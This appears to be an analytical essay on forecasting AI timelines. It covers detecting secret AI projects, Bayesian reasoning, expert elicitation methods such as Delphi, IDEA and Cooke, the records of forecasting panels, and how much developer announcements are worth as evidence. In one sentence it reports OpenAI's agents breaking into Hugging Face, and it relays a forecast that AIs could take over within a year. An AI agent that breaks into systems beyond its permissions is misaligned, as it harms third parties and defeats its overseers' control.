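A government, or a company working for one, might try to build an advanced AI secretly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses ten ways of detecting such a project. Five need no cooperation from the suspected country: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

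How well these methods work depends mostly on the project's size. The example training run described earlier needed 35,000 chips and 49 megawatts, which a country could pass off as a factory. A run 100 times as large would need substations, power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI estimates the power of known data centres partly by counting the cooling fans in such photographs, which is much easier when a company has announced where it is building.

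The planners could divide the larger run among 100 small sites. But if each site independently had a 3% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one would be exposed is 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The planners would also have to move data between the sites quickly enough to train a single model.

Chip purchases leave records, but smugglers can get around them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median would supply four of the smaller runs. The width of the range matters as much as the median, because the number of chips in doubt is large enough that it could include a hidden project's supply.

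Researchers are harder to hide than chips, because the good ones have colleagues who notice when they stop publishing or answering emails. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the Allies were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Employees may also talk. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI companies, but it doesn't protect someone on a secret government project.

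The next table gives invented yearly chances that each trace exposes a large project and a small, careful one.

| Trace | Large project | Small, careful project |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10% | 2% |
| Buildings | 15% | 3% |
| Chip purchases | 15% | 5% |
| Hiring and missing researchers | 5% | 2% |
| Leaks and spies | 20% | 10% |
| At least one of these | 51% | 20% |

The bottom row treats the traces as independent, but a country that hides its power lines well probably hides its chip orders well too, so the true totals would be somewhat lower.

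Syria's secret nuclear reactor at al-Kibar suggests that the right-hand column isn't absurdly pessimistic. Syria began building the reactor in about 2001 and disguised it as an ordinary building. Foreign intelligence services identified it only in 2007, and one discovery in six years is a rate of about 17% a year. But we only know about the projects that somebody eventually found, so a rate based on them will be too high.

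### What silence is worth

If nobody has found a hidden project, it is less likely that one exists. How much less depends on how good the search was. Let p be the chance the forecaster gave to a hidden project at the start, d the chance that it would come to light in any one year, and n the number of quiet years:

P(project exists) = p(1 − d)ⁿ / (p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p)

Suppose she started at 20%. If a project would have a 50% chance of exposure each year, two quiet years bring her down to 6%:

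(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) = 0.06

If the chance of exposure were only 20% a year, her estimate after two years of silence would be 14%. Silence is therefore decent evidence against a large project but rather weak evidence against a small one. If she considers the two sizes equally likely, her estimate falls to 10%. Any project that has stayed secret for two years is then probably (72%) the small, careful one, so she should also expect less from it.

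A forecaster has to distinguish between intelligence agencies finding no secret project and the public hearing of none, because an agency may find a project and keep quiet to protect its sources. If agencies have a 50% chance of finding a project each year and tell the public about 40% of what they find, a newspaper reader has a 20% chance of hearing about it each year. When no project has been reported, officials with clearances could therefore put the probability that one exists at 6% and the reader could put it at 14%, without either having made a mistake.

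The estimate won't keep falling towards zero either, because someone may start a project later. If a new project has a 5% chance of starting each year, her estimate levels off at about 5%, even with a 50% chance of exposure.

The possibility of a hidden project doesn't matter much for a forecast about a named developer such as OpenAI. It matters more for a forecast about whether anyone will build a dangerous system, but the effect can still be small. Suppose a forecaster gives the known developers a combined 30% chance by some date, and thinks a hidden project would have a 20% chance if it existed. If she thinks there is a 6% chance that it exists, her total rises from 30% to 31%. If she thinks there is a 14% chance, it rises to 32%. The hidden project would have to be either quite likely to exist or unusually capable to matter as much as a few months of internal lead at the known companies.

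### The Soviet bomb and the Iraqi weapons

American intelligence analysts have made estimates like these about nuclear weapons since the 1940s. In 1948 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one by mid-1953. It repeated those dates in July 1949. The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the date the CIA considered most probable and ten months before the earliest date it thought possible.

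The analysts had used a reasonable method. They believed the Soviets were short of good uranium ore, so they estimated how long it would take to get enough for a bomb. They didn't know how much uranium the Soviets had taken from occupied Germany or could get from the mines of Eastern Europe. The Soviets had also saved years of design work because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy in the American bomb project, had given them the plans.

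An AI forecaster who counts chips uses a very similar method and could miss the same two things. A project may have inputs she hasn't counted, or it may steal the result. Theft would be even more valuable in AI. Fuchs could hand over only a design, and the Soviets still had to make plutonium, but someone who steals a model's parameters has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so most of the traces in the table would be much fainter.

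In 2002, American intelligence agencies made the opposite error and overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. Their joint National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of the agencies thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

In the formula for quiet years, silence never raises the estimate, whatever the value of d. Even if Iraq could hide a programme perfectly, d would be zero and silence would leave the estimate unchanged. But after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear work was far more advanced than anyone in Washington had realised, and analysts did not want to miss such work again. When later searches turned up little, many analysts made the mistake of treating this as a sign of how well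 Iraq was hiding things.

The analysts also put too much weight on a few sources. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Suppose a real hidden project has a 50% chance of producing an alarming report in a given year, and an innocent site, such as a cryptocurrency mine, has a 5% chance. One report raises a 20% estimate that the site is a hidden project to 71%. A second, independent report would raise it to 96%, but a second article based on the same informant should leave it at 71%. AI forecasters risk the same mistake if they treat a dozen commentators as independent evidence when all of them announced shorter timelines after reading the same METR assessment.

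Two famous mistakes could mislead readers about how well analysts usually do. *Misestimation* (Montgomery and Mount, 2014) found that the wider American record on foreign nuclear programmes was mixed, with overestimates more common than underestimates. The Soviet bomb is therefore a poor guide to the usual direction of error, although people tend to remember it because such surprises are frightening.

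Secrecy leads analysts both to underestimate and to overestimate capabilities because it leaves them with little except what they already believed. In 1949 they believed that the Soviet Union was technically backward, and in 2002 that Saddam Hussein was a habitual liar with something to hide. Better evidence would have corrected either belief. The people keeping the secret may also want to look stronger or weaker than they are. Stalin had good reason to hide his progress, while Saddam didn't want Iran to know how weak he was.

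AI companies have motives both to understate and to overstate their progress. A developer that fears regulation may play down how fast it is moving, and METR found that Anthropic's public report in August understated its acceleration. A developer that is selling shares would rather look fast. A forecaster who allows for secrecy should therefore move her median a few months earlier to account for the well-documented internal lead. For everything else, she should widen her range on both sides, because only ever moving the date earlier would repeat the reasoning of 2002.

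The nuclear record overstates the problem of secrecy in one respect, because AI companies show the public more of what they can do than Stalin's atomic bomb program did. OpenAI and Anthropic release a new model every few months, and anyone can test it. Each release shows what the company could do a short time before, so forecasters don't have to wait years to correct an error about a known developer. The companies' researchers also change jobs, talk to journalists and sometimes resign in public.

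A hidden AI project may be harder to detect than a bomb project was. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust within a week of the Soviet test, which showed that the Soviets had a bomb. Training an AI leaves no such trace in the air. Plutonium also has few peaceful uses that could explain a secret supply, whereas a data centre full of AI chips could be running a chatbot or a shopping site's recommendations. Even an inspector inside the building might not be able to tell what the chips were for unless she was allowed to see what they were computing.

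## Asking experts

A forecaster who can't see inside a company, and can't tell which laboratory step a novice would fail at, can ask people who know more. The simplest way is a survey, in which each person answers once without seeing anyone else's answer. A survey can reach thousands of people, but some will answer in a hurry, and nobody finds out if a quarter of them misread the question.

Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting probabilities from experts, usually a small group, and combining them. The experts all get the same briefing, give ranges and reasons as well as a best guess, and can revise their answers before someone combines them using a rule fixed in advance.

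### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, partly because people in meetings defer to whoever is senior or loudest. A facilitator sends every expert the question and some background, and the experts reply privately with an estimate and their reasons. The facilitator sends back the reasons without names, along with a summary of the estimates, usually the median and the range of the middle half. The experts then revise their estimates, and anyone still far from the rest explains why. The process usually ends after two to four rounds, when the estimates change little.

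In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires and some corrections by the organisers, the highest answer was about twice the lowest. Nobody could check whether the answers had become more accurate, and people also converge when they get tired of defending an unpopular number.

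The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has experts answer privately but also lets them talk to one another. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps. Each expert first investigates the question alone. For a quantity such as a date, she gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies in that range. The group then sees all the answers and discusses them with a facilitator, who tries to bring out differences in evidence or interpretation and doesn't push for agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually with a simple average.

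The stated confidence matters because one person's range may be much more cautious than another's. Suppose an expert's best guess is that a system is 6 years away, and she is 60% sure that it will take between 2 and 20. To compare her with colleagues, the facilitator stretches her range to a common level, such as 80%:

lower end = 6 − (6 − 2) × 80/60 = 0.7 years

upper end = 6 + (20 − 6) × 80/60 = 24.7 years

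This is only a convention, since her real 80% range could have a different shape.

Neither procedure checks whether the experts estimate well. Roger Cooke's classical model, from his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), does so by testing their calibration, or how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Besides the real questions, the experts answer perhaps ten or twenty "seed" questions whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn. For each one, they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These split the possible values into four bins, and for a well-calibrated expert the true value should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

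With N seed questions, let s be the share of true answers that actually landed in a bin and p the share that should have. The model adds up the following over the four bins:

2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

The expert's calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It is calculated from the result using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows the score for 20 seed questions, with misses split evenly between too high and too low and the other answers split evenly above and below the median.

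| True answers outside the expert's 90% ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.006 |

The model multiplies an expert's calibration score by a second score, which is higher when her ranges are narrower, and the product is her weight. Anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. For example, the expert who missed four might have a narrowness score of 1, and the one who missed eight might have 1.7 because his ranges are narrower. Her weight would then be 0.62 and his 0.01, so he would contribute less than 2% of the combined answer.

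Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, found that weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers are known, beat weighting them equally in most of 33 studies. They tested both methods on seed questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. Good seed questions are hard to find for AI, and Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating experts. Next month's benchmark scores would supply some, but someone who predicts those well may be no better than others at forecasting 2028.

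### Combining three answers

Suppose a facilitator asks for the chance that OpenAI has its automated researcher by the end of March 2028. An outside specialist says 5%, a trained forecaster says 30% and a company researcher says 70%. The mean is 35% and the median is 30%. Their odds are 0.053, 0.43 and 2.33. The geometric mean of these odds is the cube root of their product, 0.375, which converts to a probability of 0.375/1.375, or 27%.

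The mean is defensible if the forecaster thinks one of the three experts has the right picture of the world and each is equally likely to be that one, because it then gives the overall probability. But for rare events, one person's estimate can account for nearly all of the mean. If nine people put the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%, the mean is 2.1%, while the median is 0.1%.

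A median is therefore safer when someone may have misread the question or may be exaggerating on purpose. But it discards information about how the answers are spread. Answers of 29%, 30% and 99% have the same median as 5%, 30% and 70%, though most people would interpret the two sets differently.

The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when every expert is competent and has a real reason for being confident. It rightly treats a move from 1% to 0.1% as a big one, since that takes about as much evidence as a move from 50% to 9%. But this also means that a single careless answer near zero can badly distort the result. If the specialist had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would hardly change, at 33%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 9%.

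None of these rules accounts for whether the experts share their evidence. If three experts all start at 50%, and each moves to 30% after seeing independent evidence that the others haven't seen, the combined estimate should be 7%, lower than any of their own. If all three moved because they had read the same METR report, it should stay at 30%. Real panels are somewhere in between, so it is worth collecting the experts' reasons along with their numbers.

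The facilitator should spend most of her time on the gap between 5% and 70%, because it is much larger than the gap between 27% and 35%. The specialist may have had a stricter definition of the system in mind.

### The main panels

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, in which 352 researchers gave a pooled 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2061. Researchers from Asia expected it in roughly 30 years and those from North America in 74. Both groups had published at the same two conferences, so something other than the technical evidence must have caused much of the difference.

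The 2022 survey gave a date of 2060, and the 2023 survey gave 2047. Sarma and colleagues add that the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier between the two. ChatGPT came out in the interval, and it's hard to think of anything else that would move thousands of researchers' forecasts by 13 years in a single year. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is still a useful record of what the profession thought, but it didn't have respondents discuss their forecasts or revise them in a second round, and it didn't test their calibration.

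The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast better, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how 339 experts answer new questions every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts are well below what the heads of AI companies predict.

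The institute asked about AGI in April and May 2026. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misquote it. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. This calculation treats the median answers as if they came from one person. The definition is also demanding, since the system has to be on sale, outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An automated researcher that OpenAI kept to itself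 would not count, so the panel's 2050 date is only weak evidence about whether OpenAI can meet its 2028 goal.

Such results are easy to misreport. In one of the institute's reports, a question described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each as the closest match. The average expert said 23% for the "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability, then changed the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The first wording was wrong because someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" could think there was no chance of the majority choosing it.

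The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) outlines the stages. Participants forecast alone, then debated in groups of only superforecasters or only specialists, then debated in mixed groups, and could revise their forecasts at each stage. The debates did little to bring the two sides closer. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and about 0.4% among superforecasters.

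No large panel is known to have reported since METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November. The latest wave of LEAP, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), closed on 10 June. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

Only individual reactions are available from after the report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, revises strongly towards earlier automation of AI research and more moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a much more alarming prediction from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. These are serious people, but their reactions are a poor substitute for a panel because people who read a report and don't change their minds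 seldom write a post about it. A forecaster who wants the panel's view has to use the one from spring, which is out of date.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known answers, including several about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual result on each of four AI benchmarks.

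| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (academic exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress. Their four misses all resulted from the same advance in language models, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

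Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about all these technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. That may be part of why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall.

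The tournament also showed that taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, a large gain for very little effort. But even the median didn't beat an algorithm that just extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suits such an algorithm, so the result doesn't prove that human forecasts are useless, but it does suggest that anyone who overrides a trend on an expert's advice should have a specific reason. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so Cooke-style weights based on forecasts of next year's benchmarks would not have helped anyone decide whom to believe about 2100.

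Forecasts have underestimated AI progress in other cases too. Respondents to the first AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models were doing so by about 2023. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on the MATH benchmark in mid-2022. The median forecast was about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), specialists had expected an even lower score than the professional forecasters did. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP wave in which the median expert forecast a best score of 14% on a coding benchmark in 2026. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring wave, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. Before that survey ended, Claude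 Mythos Preview already had a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which the median respondent expected to happen after 2030. When the researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 could already do this, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

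The experts were not necessarily now committed to a risk of 1.5%. Someone who thinks an ability is more than five years off may imagine it arriving in a world with better laboratory robots and many more skilled users, and estimate the risk in that world. They might have given a lower number if they had known that the ability existed in 2025. A facilitator can avoid this problem by attaching a date to the condition as well as to the outcome.

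Experts have also predicted advances in AI too early, sometimes by decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and that it was obvious deep learning would outperform them within five years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, with AI perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress turned out to be only slightly faster than before. In 2026 he made the opposite error, expecting less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic.

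The institute also asked people to predict the result of the laboratory trial with novices, in which AI made no clear difference. They probably overestimated AI here too, though by less. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the result. Their estimates also moved much closer together once they had seen the data and one another's forecasts. Debate alone had not brought estimates together in the 2022 tournament.

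Studies of older technology forecasts cover far more cases. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only two clearly affected accuracy. Short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Experts did have one advantage, in that more of the events they predicted eventually happened. The researchers concluded that experts are best for forecasting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best for forecasting when.

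In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons or vehicles. Fye and colleagues likewise found computing and robotics easier to predict than other technologies, though they couldn't explain why.

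This is moderately encouraging for a forecast about AI software, and less so for one about what AI will do in a laboratory or a factory. But in both studies someone had to judge whether vaguely worded old forecasts had come true, and they may have judged generously. Most of those forecasts also had no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were calibrated. And "information technology" in the 1990s mostly meant sensors, networks and faster chips, which improved along well-known trends, whereas an automated researcher may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet.

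### Whom to ask

Company researchers know most about the newest models. Mowshowitz points out that insiders had been warning for months that progress was fast, and METR's data largely supported their warnings. But insiders also have shares, employers and reputations to think about, and people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to work on it. Even a candid insider may not know the answer. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

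Outside specialists know what a task involves but often haven't followed how well AI does it, which seems to be what went wrong with the virology test. They may also be poor at estimating probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own area. In the laboratory trial, for example, the superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than the specialists in biosecurity and virology did.

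Trained forecasters are good at turning evidence into probabilities, at least on questions that resolve fairly soon. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms found that the crowd's probabilities generally matched how often things happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. These forecasters see only public evidence, so their knowledge of the best models is months out of date. They also learn, correctly, that most dramatic things don't happen, but this expectation made their forecasts about the Olympiad worse.

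80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which compares five kinds of expert, concludes that no group's forecasts are especially reliable. A sensible response is to ask each group only about what it knows well. For OpenAI's automated researcher, company staff could say how often agents needed human help last month and on what kinds of task. Machine learning academics could say whether reaching the goal seems to require a new idea. Virologists could say at which step of a protocol most attempts fail, without having to predict what AI will be able to do. Trained forecasters could then read all the answers and estimate the probability. None of the big panels works quite like this, so there is no record to show how much it would help.

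### AI models as experts

A forecaster can also ask an AI. She can have it play a panel of specialists, as SaferAI did for most of its cyber-attack scenarios, or have it search for evidence and then give its own best estimate.

AI models' own forecasts have improved very quickly. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the answers. In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In early September two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

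In another comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points per question. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. Adding weaker bots to a good team made it worse, so it is useful to test bots, as well as people, before averaging their forecasts.

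These contests may overstate how useful AI is for forecasting this subject. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that many of ForecastBench's questions concern data series such as interest rates and share prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a motive to find fault, but the point is correct. Unlike a question about next month's interest rate, a question about the first automated researcher has no long history to draw on and no quick answer.

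Forecasts of developers' goals are also mostly conditional, and AI has been weak at conditional questions. About a year ago, the institute found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the specialists still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an ordinary intelligent person.

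Role-play has a further problem. Ten simulated experts from one model look like a panel, but they share the same training data and much the same mistakes. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten people whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 provide as much information as 2.7 independent forecasters, while ten personas played by a model, with a correlation of 0.9, provide as much as 1.1. The personas' agreement also makes the result look more certain than it is, and SaferAI's overly narrow ranges may be an example of this. A model asked to answer as a typical virologist may well reproduce what virologists had written by the time it was trained, including their belief that AI wouldn't match them until after 2030.

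An AI's estimate deserves about as much weight as that of one good forecaster who has read everything public but has no inside information, however many personas the AI plays. Its main advantage is that a forecaster can question it at little expense and many more times than a human panel would tolerate. She can ask the same question in twenty wordings to see how much the wording matters. She can also ask for the chance that developers continue at full speed, the chance of success if they do and the chance if they don't, and check whether these are consistent with the overall probability it gives when she asks directly.

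## What the developer's own statement is worth as evidence

The people who know the most about a developer's newest models also gain the most from praising them. Their announcements can still be evidence that a goal is achievable, but the evidence is weaker the more likely they would have been to make the same announcement if the goal were out of reach.

### The rule

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement | achievable) / P(statement | not achievable)

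Suppose a forecaster thinks, before considering the announcement, that a developer has a 20% chance of being able to meet its date. The odds are the chance that it can divided by the chance that it can't, or 0.25. If the developer would announce its goal 90% of the time if it could meet the date and 60% of the time if it couldn't, the announcement multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5. The odds rise to 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. A more careful developer might announce the goal 80% of the time if it could meet the date and only 20% of the time if it couldn't. Its announcement would multiply the odds by 4, raising the probability from 20% to 50%.

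The prior has to leave out the evidence behind the developer's announcement. If the forecaster based her 20% prior partly on OpenAI's published success rates, she has already used some of what OpenAI knows, so the likelihood ratio for its announcement should be closer to 1.

Silence can be more informative than an announcement. If the first developer quietly dropped its goal, the ratio would be 10% to 40%, or 0.25, and her 20% estimate would fall to 6%. Checking whether a company still repeats last year's date is therefore useful.

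### What makes an announcement cheap

A developer that needs investors or researchers has a reason to announce an ambitious goal whether or not it can reach it, because investors pay for what they think a company will become and good researchers want to work where the next breakthrough will happen. A public offering strengthens that reason but also makes false statements legally risky. Companies limit that risk with disclaimers. For example, Tesla's January 2025 earnings call opened with a warning that actual results "could differ materially" from its executives' forecasts (Fortune, 2025).

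Rivalry also pushes the ratio towards 1, because a company whose rivals have all announced a goal looks timid if it doesn't. In *Import AI 455*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) lists five organisations with some version of the goal of automating AI research: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-ups Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil. DeepMind's version is that automating alignment research "should be done when feasible", which commits it to very little. The fifth announcement adds hardly any evidence to the first four. Treating all five as independent, with a ratio of 1.5 each, would overstate the evidence by raising the probability that anybody can automate AI research from 20% to 65%.

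Outsiders seldom see the motive behind a public act, but the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed one. In an October 2022 email, which Willison reproduces on his blog, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model people could run on their own computers. One of his reasons was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded", though anyone who saw only the release would probably have called it generous.

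How much to trust a developer's statement also depends on where the developer makes it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* recommends believing precise claims in Anthropic's system cards but not putting much trust in its chief executive's offhand remarks, which is a sensible way to treat any company. It gives the reason that more people and procedures help prevent falsehoods in system cards.

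### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that would waste the money, time or reputation of somebody who didn't mean what they said. Such acts help a forecaster judge whether a developer believes its own forecast, but they can't show that the forecast is right.

Some invented numbers show how much this is worth. Suppose a developer's leaders would believe in their goal 90% of the time if it were achievable, and 30% of the time if it weren't, since people tend to believe in what they work on. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that they would announce it whatever they believed. The ratio for the announcement is:

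(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 1.46

If their actions convince the forecaster that they mean it, the ratio rises to 0.9/0.3, or 3, and her estimate rises from 20% to 43% instead of 27%. More proof of sincerity can't raise it further, so to go higher she would need a reason to think these people are hard to fool.

An act that a developer takes at its own expense can be evidence for a claim other than the one being forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump banned the company from government agencies and the defence secretary called it a "supply-chain risk". Because the refusal was expensive, it is good evidence that Anthropic cares about those two uses, but it is almost no help in forecasting when anyone will automate AI research.

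### Which acts of 2026 pass the test

Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase commitments are strong evidence that it doesn't expect AI to stop improving. They are weaker evidence that it expects to build an automated researcher, because a company that planned only to sell a great deal of ordinary AI could sensibly make the same commitments. In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he doesn't buy more compute if AGI is imminent. The question is fair, but holding back doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere. A company has to pay for the chips it ordered for 2027 even if the customers who need them don't arrive until 2029, so a company that is sure AGI is coming but unsure when should buy less compute than it hopes to use.

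A delay is better evidence that a developer believes its own forecast when nothing forced the delay. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and a company that privately doubted its 2028 goal would have had to respond to those too. Without any such incident, Anthropic put off training its next model for six weeks and moved over 100 people from other work to safety and security. If its leaders thought the next model would be only slightly better than the last, they would be giving up progress to guard against a danger they didn't expect. Cynics can reply that a reputation for caution is worth a six-week delay. That explanation seems less convincing for the reassigned staff, who could otherwise have been improving products.

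Admitting a dangerous result hurts a developer's reputation if people conclude that the developer was careless. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two University of Sydney professors wrote that the incident showed a "gross failure of security governance", not an emerging superintelligence, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. However, OpenAI had limited choice about admitting the break-in, because the victim was another company and was unlikely to keep quiet.

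Anthropic's invitation to METR was probably the most informative act of the year. A company whose talk of acceleration was empty would have been foolish to let outsiders study its records for 11 weeks. The invitation would have been riskier, and so stronger evidence, if Anthropic had had no control over what METR could publish, or if the reviewers had been strangers. According to Mother Jones, METR has admitted that some of its people are socially close to staff at AI developers.

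Both companies had an interest in looking fast, but Anthropic published an understated risk report in August, and OpenAI gave a modest figure for its own acceleration in November. A company trying to create hype would have done the opposite. Anthropic may have had another motive, because a higher number would have brought it closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

Together, these acts make it hard to believe that the leaders of either company think their talk of powerful AI is nonsense. They are much weaker evidence for particular dates, because almost everything OpenAI did in 2026 would also have made sense for a company that expected its automated researcher in 2031 instead of March 2028.

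### A graded sample of forecasts

A developer's record is the best guide to how easily its leaders fool themselves. The table lists eight dated claims with a grade for each. Most of the wording comes from the speakers' own documents and talks or from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Result |
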